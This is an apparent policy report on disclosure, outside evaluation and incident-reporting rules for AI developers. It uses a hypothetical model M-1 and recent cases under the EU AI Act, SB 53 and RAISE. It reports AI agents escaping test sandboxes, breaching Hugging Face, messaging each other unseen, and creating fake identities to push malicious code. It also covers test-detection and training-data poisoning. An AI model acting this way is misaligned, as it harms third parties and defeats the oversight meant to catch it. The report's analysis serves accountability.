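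A hosted product should also name the model underneath it. Users of Cursor's Composer 2 learned that it was built on Kimi when a developer traced it. Most of the duties above would not reach a company that changes someone else's model only slightly, so a duty to name the base model would have to fall on whoever offers the product. Chae and colleagues describe a related problem with open-weight models. Developers rarely explain in any standard way how other models influenced their own, for example by generating its training data, so someone building on such a model can't tell whether the way it refuses requests came from another developer. A company whose product uses several models could list them all and identify in each API response which one answered.

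These duties are much easier to meet than a duty to publish source code, but they also give users less. Tern's users can take its source and run their own version of the blog platform, whereas knowing that M-1 has moved from version 12 to version 13 only helps a user ask better questions about the change.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that disclosure would help their competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding information on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators. Google said that exact figures for training computation, combined with details such as the architecture, could reveal its "proprietary approach" and perhaps help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned that describing the training data could make data poisoning easier. An attacker who knows which websites a developer takes training data from might plant misleading text there for the next model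 to learn from.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers and stay in business. IBM also published an estimated cost of $10 million for one model. IBM's example is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because that model was small, with about eight billion weights, and a rival would gain less from copying it. Google's objection is more convincing for the exact figures behind its best models. It doesn't justify hiding version numbers or the existence of a safety test, since neither would reveal how to train a model.

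The security objection also depends on how much detail developers disclose. Eight companies in the Index, including Google and Anthropic, publicly described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that such descriptions weaken security little or not at all. Publishing a list of every server and its defences obviously would weaken it. Some secrecy about training data has little to do with security, because a developer facing copyright lawsuits has a reason not to say what it copied.

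A law can answer many of these objections by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Marlow could publish version numbers, change logs, the names of base models and summaries of its tests. Companies building on M-1 would also receive the technical details they need, under a duty of confidentiality. The regulator would receive the exact computing figures, the full list of data sources and the filtering rules. The Affero GPL does not allow this, because anyone entitled to the source gets all of it and may pass it on.

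SB 53 already allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is better than letting them omit a topic silently, since readers can see that something is missing. But Marlow decides what to redact, so the rule depends on an official sometimes asking for the unredacted text.

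Confidential filing has a similar weakness. The EU's technical documentation could sit unread in Marlow's offices if the AI Office never requests it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argues more broadly in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that recent laws and voluntary commitments rely increasingly on private disclosure, which can't create public trust or accountability by itself. The report covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The Partnership's argument is strongest for information that people outside government would use. A hospital choosing between two hosted models needs to know which safety tests each has passed and whether the version it tested is still running, and it can't get that information from a confidential file in a regulator's office.

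## How can outsiders evaluate a model they can reach only through its owner?

Outsiders can learn from published documents what Marlow found when it tested M-1. To check those findings, an outsider has to test the model too, and if Marlow hosts it, Marlow decides what the tester may see. Each kind of access in this table lets an evaluator answer questions that the kinds above it do not.

| What Marlow provides | A question that an evaluator can now answer |
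|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Does M-1 still refuse a dangerous request when a user rephrases it? |
| Answers with probabilities | How likely is a harmful answer that never appeared in a few hundred tries? |
| Fine-tuning | How little extra training would remove M-1's refusals? |
| Weights and internal activations | Does M-1 behave well only when it recognises a test? |
| Documents and interviews with staff | Did Marlow run a safety test, get a bad result and leave it out of its report? |

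Access to a model's token probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. A language model produces text one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token at each step. Suppose M-1 begins a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, since the chance of seeing none is 0.999^3000, or about 0.05. With the probabilities, the evaluator could estimate the rate from a handful of requests by adding up the chances of the opening words that lead to a harmful answer.

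Fine-tuning shows what M-1 could do if someone removed its restraints. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses may still contain the answers, and a little further training may bring them out. With the weights, an evaluator can also study activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates while producing an answer. If a pattern appears whenever M-1 processes an obvious test, the evaluator can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse.

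*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to prompts and answers "black-box" and access to weights and activations "white-box", with "gray-box" in between. It calls access to documents and other resources "outside-the-box". An evaluator can have access to the model without access to the documents, or the reverse, so one with M-1's weights may know nothing about the tests Marlow discarded.

Early audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access, which means sending a model prompts and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need more. The weights let them calculate which inputs will defeat a model's safeguards instead of guessing, and the developer's documents help them choose better tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum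 for any audit, partly because it carries less risk than deeper access. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the owner gives the evaluator the same system as everyone else.

By 2026, outsiders often had only API access, at the developer's discretion. Only a few evaluators had deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives as examples the UK and US government institutes and pilot projects with two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. It describes the middle level, which combines grey-box access with substantial information about the model, as "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today". The highest level, which remains experimental, adds white-box access and more than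 20 business days of testing.

### Testing on the owner's terms

An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour sends many of the same prompts a criminal would, so Marlow's abuse filters might close the evaluator's account even if nobody at the company wanted to suppress criticism. Its terms of service could also forbid such testing, as Mistral AI's terms do even for customers who hold the weights. A company can invoke such terms even when a licence lets people change the code, as Bambu Lab did when it used its cloud terms against a developer.

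Evaluators may also test a different version from the one customers use. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

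A dishonest owner could recognise an evaluator's account and send its requests to a more cautious version of the model, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. A regulator could check for this by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the answers. Private researchers would probably break the terms of service by doing the same.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments to protect researchers, including those who attack a system to find its weaknesses (red teaming). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do public-interest research in good faith and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for that research. Researchers need both because a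 company can stop most projects without going to court, simply by closing an account. The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only one to decide who acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves.

Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a centre to pass each report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

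The EU's Code of Practice has since adopted a version of the safe harbour. In its safety and security chapter, developers of models with systemic risk promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators the developer has selected, so a researcher who buys an API account may not be protected.

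### Who can demand access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer must then provide access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but they could plausibly count as other technical means. If Marlow refused, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Marlow's $900 million revenue would be $27 million.

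This power applies equally to published and hosted models, and Marlow can't avoid it by closing an account. But only the Commission can use it, so a university that suspected a problem with M-1 could do no more than ask officials to look into it. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations, including rules for choosing the experts, and those rules will largely determine how independent the experts are.

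The Code of Practice makes outside evaluation more routine. Signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no one suitable. They must also give some evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Marlow would choose the evaluators, though, and could decline to sign the code. California's SB 53 requires less than the code does. Marlow must describe how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and it could comply by reporting that none did.

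Government institutes depend on agreements with developers for access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute has also tested models from both companies before release. In September 2026, however, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

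Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The UK government still says its institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment, as it told an MP on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the British tests now come after the American ones. Even so, the UK institute may have to wait for a foreign government's permission to test a model that people in Britain will use.

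### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has published reviews of Anthropic's safety claims based on material the company does not make public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal risk report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

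For its November assessment, METR had much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees. They also saw training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Markus Brinsa, a consultant, reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

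METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. No API user could have made this estimate, because it depended partly on models that Anthropic had never released.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed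 that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers could not check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny says the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least knew roughly what was missing.

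The remaining evidence supports a much vaguer conclusion. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but reasonable alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have to trust METR to accept "about twice as fast" instead of that whole range.

A committee of British MPs then asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), though she accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and requested one by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). His argument is persuasive, because Anthropic had justified the redactions by the risk that rival developers would learn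 from the redacted material, and a committee can read a document without publishing it.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. In early 2026, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. The two projects had different subjects, though, and a company's research speed is probably a more valuable secret than its agents' behaviour.

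### The costs of deeper access

An evaluator who holds a developer's secrets becomes a target for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The danger would be greater if METR held copies of the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the developer's machines, but then it can watch what they do.

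Testing can also harm people outside the experiment. Anthropic says that in nine of the UK institute's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and no longer does so by default. Bot Mutiny notes that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A rule that requires owners to give evaluators models without safeguards should therefore also require evaluators to contain those models.

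Independence is harder to secure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR takes donations and refuses payment from AI companies, but accepts access to their models and free use of them. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research.

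Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. It also notes METR's admission that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to annoy Anthropic, but they can't show what it would do if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement. Bank supervisors don't face that threat because the law guarantees their access.

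The same scrutiny would be a much greater burden for a small developer. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's time, plus the hours Anthropic's employees spent answering questions and preparing data. A start-up with ten staff might have to stop other work to support such a project, and it could lose a large customer if its release were delayed by 20 business days. The Code of Practice allows smaller companies to ask the EU's AI Office for help. A rule could also require API access from every covered developer and reserve embedded evaluators for the few whose models pose the greatest risks.

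### When the weights are public

If Marlow published M-1, evaluators could measure its probabilities, fine-tune it and study its activations without asking anyone, provided they could afford the hardware to run it. They would still need Marlow's cooperation to see its documents or interview its staff.

They also wouldn't know how a particular company ran M-1 for its customers, because a host can change a model without announcing it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial APIs for four of Meta's Llama models and to copies they ran from Meta's published weights. The answers differed statistically for 11 of the 31 services. An outsider can run this test without the host's permission, though it doesn't show what the host changed or whether the change matters for safety. If Marlow kept the weights, nobody outside the company would have a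 reference copy for comparison.

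## Who can see and report an incident in each mode?

Even a well-tested model can help someone do serious harm. Suppose a criminal uses M-1 to break into a payroll company, copies the bank details of 200,000 workers and locks the company out of its own computers for four days. The attack causes $40 million in damage but no physical injuries. For the mode where only Marlow's staff use M-1, suppose instead that M-1 does all this by itself during an internal test.

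The payroll company will probably notice the break-in first, but it sees only what happened on its own machines. It may not be able to tell that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Logs of the attacker's requests to the model could show this, and who has those logs depends on whether the model is released or served.

| Deployment mode | Who may hold the request logs and notice M-1's part | Who can cut the attacker off from M-1 |
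|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The attacker alone, or a company that hosts M-1 for the attacker | That host, if there is one |
| Licensed copy on a customer's servers | The customer | The customer |
| API | Marlow | Marlow |
| Marlow's own chat application | Marlow | Marlow |
| Another company's cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Staff use only | Marlow | Marlow |

If Marlow served the model through an API, it could close the attacker's account during the attack and tighten its filters for everyone else. It might still miss the attack, because a criminal's requests can look much like those of a company testing its own defences. If the model runs on a customer's servers, Marlow can end the licence but may be unable to switch the model off remotely.

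Once M-1's weights are published, who can see an attacker's requests depends on where the model runs. If the attacker runs it on a private computer, no outsider can see or stop the requests. If the attacker rents it from an independent host, the host can see the requests and close the account, but Marlow may not know that this customer exists.

The same difference would limit a power that California is considering. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Marlow could obey such an order for its API. The state could also order known hosts of published weights to stop, but private copies would keep running.

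### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of RAISE published by the New York State Senate lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
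- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

The payroll attack fits none of these categories. It injured nobody, its damage was 4% of the billion-dollar threshold, and M-1 was following its user's instructions rather than deceiving Marlow. So Marlow would not have to report the attack to either state, even if its staff had watched it happen.

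The EU's AI Act has no comparable threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, the environment or property. The payroll attack would probably qualify as serious harm to property.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
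| California SB 53 | The frontier developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The frontier developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the European Commission, the EU duty also requires providers of models with systemic risk, open-source or not, to document serious incidents and report possible corrective measures.

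New York's wording makes delay harder. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so Marlow could argue that it hadn't discovered one until its lawyers decided that the event qualified. In New York, the 72 hours would start once Marlow had enough facts for a reasonable belief, whatever its lawyers had decided.

Neither state requires independent hosts to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act, and SB 53 defines the term in nearly the same way. If the payroll attack had caused $2 billion in damage through another company's cloud, the cloud company would have had the evidence but no duty to report the attack. Marlow would have been required to report it, but might not have known about it unless its contract required the cloud company to disclose such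 attacks.

A report can also be very short. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by CounselStack, the state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. Anyone can file a report, including a host or the payroll company, but the state must review only developers' reports. New York's act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for *large* frontier developers. Smaller developers must also report, but the act sets no fine for those that don't.

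Neither California nor New York has published figures on how often developers report incidents. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, and New York's is due a year later. Both summaries will contain only anonymised totals, and both states exempt the individual reports from public-records requests.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

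In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had developed the models, was running them and was their only user in these tests, so it was better placed than anyone to see what they did, but Hugging Face noticed first. Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It told the police and published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

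A company can have all the logs and still learn of an incident late if nobody is reading them. OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what this behavior meant. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

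California decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had tentatively reached the same conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical injury or enormous damage. The fourth arguably applied, but they doubted that a breach with limited losses and no injuries demonstrated the materially increased risk of catastrophe that it requires.

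KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, which is that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's text better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would attack a real company.

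They also object that a developer often can't know whether a model deceived it, or how much the risk has increased, until someone investigates. The law therefore requires a report only after the developer has answered the questions a report should prompt.

It is less certain whether EU law required OpenAI to report the incident. Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents as applying throughout a model's life, but the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the Act may not cover such models. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI's July and August posts don't mention a report to the AI Office, though according to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

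Even if the state laws had applied, their deadlines would not have sped up disclosure. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's rule and 4 August under California's, but it went public on 21 July. An earlier warning would have required a duty to report near misses, such as agents reaching the internet against instructions in May. The detailed account did not come until 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement, so a regulator would also need a way to require follow-up reports.

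The investigation also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI (2026) reported this in an update on 28 July and said it would notify the services' owners. The owners might never have learned of it otherwise, because a service that saw someone log in with a valid password would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent. The reporting sections of SB 53 and RAISE require notice to the authorities but not to the people or companies affected.

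OpenAI was only partly open. It invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that their review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. It also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack.

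Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and those incidents did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public therefore learned about that summer's incidents mostly from journalists, a victim and companies that chose to disclose them.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, described in the previous section, raises a different problem. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents, involving both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Dunton's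 *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that the agent also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code.

The institute used the models but did not develop them, so neither SB 53 nor RAISE would have required it to report the incident. It disclosed the incident voluntarily, and the press had the story by 6 August. On 23 October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

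SB 53 might have required Anthropic to report this case, because it covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's own frontier models, whoever is using them. But the institute knew of no real-world harm, and the fourth kind of incident includes only deception "against the frontier developer", whereas the agent used its fake identities to deceive a stranger. Under this wording, a model's lies to the public don't trigger a report unless serious harm follows, though lies to its own developer may. This limit is hard to justify, because people outside the company are less able to protect themselves than the developer is.

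The institute's role as a user also affects who can see an incident. A model's host can see the requests and answers that pass through its servers, but whoever runs an agent built on the model can see what the agent does to other computers. So even an API host may need its customers to report incidents involving agents.

### Too many reports, too many logs

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, but not so far that the regulator is buried in reports. Marlow's filters might block thousands of requests about hacking every day, many of them from students and security staff. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a sensible reason to leave out an ordinary theft of Marlow's office laptops, but a much weaker reason to leave out a break-in that one of Marlow's models carried out.

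Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting effort to the seriousness of the incident. A developer would send a brief notice for a wide range of incidents and a detailed report for a few. It could combine less urgent incidents in periodic, anonymised summaries. Marlow might send a notice about the payroll attack within days, explain it fully once its engineers had contained the damage, and give only a quarterly count of the requests it blocked. The state would still need staff who could sort these reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

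Keeping logs conflicts with privacy. If Marlow deletes every prompt immediately, as some customers pay it to do, it may be unable to reconstruct the payroll attack. If a law made every host keep every prompt for a year, hosts would hold an enormous store of medical questions, legal problems and company secrets that thieves would want. A narrower rule could require a host to preserve an account's records once it has good reason to suspect that the account was involved in an incident. This would lose some evidence, because the host may have deleted the early requests before it had reason to suspect the account.

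Reporting an incident doesn't require handing over the prompts. California's form asks only for a summary, and a customer running M-1 on its own servers could describe one to the regulator without showing Marlow what its employees had typed. If investigators later needed the full record, they could ask for it under confidentiality rules.

### Matching duties to knowledge and control

When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, her memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company "may describe limitations" on its knowledge. The reporting section of the amended act leaves this sentence out but lets developers file an amended report when they learn more. Marlow could presumably still write that it didn't know what a modifier had changed, but an express rule would make it less risky to report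 early with incomplete facts.

A more complete approach would give each company the part of the duty it can carry out. If an independent host ran the copy of M-1 used against the payroll company, it could report the dates, the account and what M-1 had done, and close the account. Marlow could test whether other copies of M-1 would give the same help and warn the other hosts it knew about. If a third company had removed M-1's refusals, only that company might be able to explain how. The companies should also have to warn one another, because the host may not understand the model's failure and Marlow may not know that it happened.

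This approach can reward ignorance, because a host that switched off its monitoring would have less to report. The law would therefore need to require a minimum level of monitoring. For an API, this could include automated checks for serious misuse and a person who responds to their alerts. OpenAI has strengthened both since July, and its responders must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

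The minimum for published weights would have to be much lower, because Marlow can't monitor strangers' computers. It could keep an address for reports, investigate credible ones and publish what it finds. If the attacker ran M-1 on a private machine, these steps might still produce nothing until the police seized the machine and found the weights on it.

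## What about models used only inside the company?

Suppose Marlow keeps M-1 for its own 600 employees, who use it to write software and to design a successor, M-2. A duty that begins when outsiders get access, by download or over a network, would never apply to M-1. But M-1 could still harm people outside Marlow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and harmed Hugging Face.

The GPL family deliberately leaves private use unrestricted. The Free Software Foundation counts the freedom to change a program and use it privately, without telling anyone, as part of software freedom. A company may install a modified GPL program on thousands of its own machines without having to give anyone the source, because in the foundation's view it is only making copies for itself. Nobody loses the freedom that copyleft protects, which is the freedom of a program's users to study and change it,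 because the user here is the company, and it already has the source. Even if the Affero GPL covers staff who use a modified program over a network, as a literal reading suggests, the company has to offer the source only to its own employees.

AI safety duties are meant to protect people a model might harm, including people who have never used it. The GPL's reason for exempting private use therefore doesn't apply to those duties.

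### Why staff use matters

AI companies already rely heavily on their own models. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers still direct and review much of that work, so the figure doesn't mean Claude runs 90% of the research. But a fault in the model could spread into most of what the company builds, including its next model.

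Companies use models internally before they release them. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He also cites METR's early 2026 finding that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Companies may never release some of their models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies held back their most dangerous models, a law triggered by release would cover only the safer ones.

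Staff may also use a model in riskier ways than customers can, because an internal version may have fewer safeguards and more permissions. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee could cause harm with such a system, either deliberately or by giving it badly written instructions.

### Four frameworks and three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that can't keep up with a changing model, and regulators who don't know what companies are running.

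| Framework | Does it cover staff use? | When must the company reassess or report? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably | When the provider judges that the model has changed materially | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Summaries every three months; yearly review of the framework | Summaries of risk, and incidents |
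| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers | As in California | As in California, plus a register of large developers |
| Federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release | Unclear, because the bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and weights, if it knows whom to ask |

A model's release is a natural date for assessing it, but internal use may have no such date. Suppose Marlow assesses M-1 in January. In February its engineers train M-1 further on the company's own code, let it launch computing jobs and connect it to other AI agents. Each change looks minor. By March M-1 can do much more than the version Marlow assessed, but if the rules let Marlow decide which changes are material, it might not have had to assess M-1 again. Summaries every three months would help, though Kwon and Casper note that these summaries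 needn't include the underlying test results.

Under the federal bill, officials could demand M-1's weights from Marlow, but they would first have to know that Marlow had trained a model the bill covers. Kwon and Casper call this circular because officials need information to establish their authority and authority to get the information.

New York partly solves this with a register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the act doesn't expressly require a list of its models. So the regulator would know about Marlow but might not know about M-1. A start-up with no product to sell might not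 have to register, because the act defines a large developer by revenue.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover staff use?

The answer depends partly on the Act's distinction between AI models and AI systems. M-1 alone is a model. If Marlow adds other components, such as a chat window or access to files, the result is a system.

The Act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". If Marlow gave its engineers in Paris a coding assistant built on M-1, it would plausibly have put a system into service.

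But the duties to evaluate M-1 and report serious incidents fall on providers of *models*. For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. Marlow could argue that legislators included own use for systems but not for models, so a model that stays inside the company is not covered.

Recital 97 offers a way around this argument. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Marlow's staff would need an interface, files and tools to make much use of M-1, so nearly any serious internal use would involve such a system. Pistillo first set out this reasoning in a December 2025 memorandum for the research organisation Apollo Research, and Kwon and Casper accept it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025)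 summarises the memorandum and calls the opposing view unpersuasive.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" already includes supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. He doubts it because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

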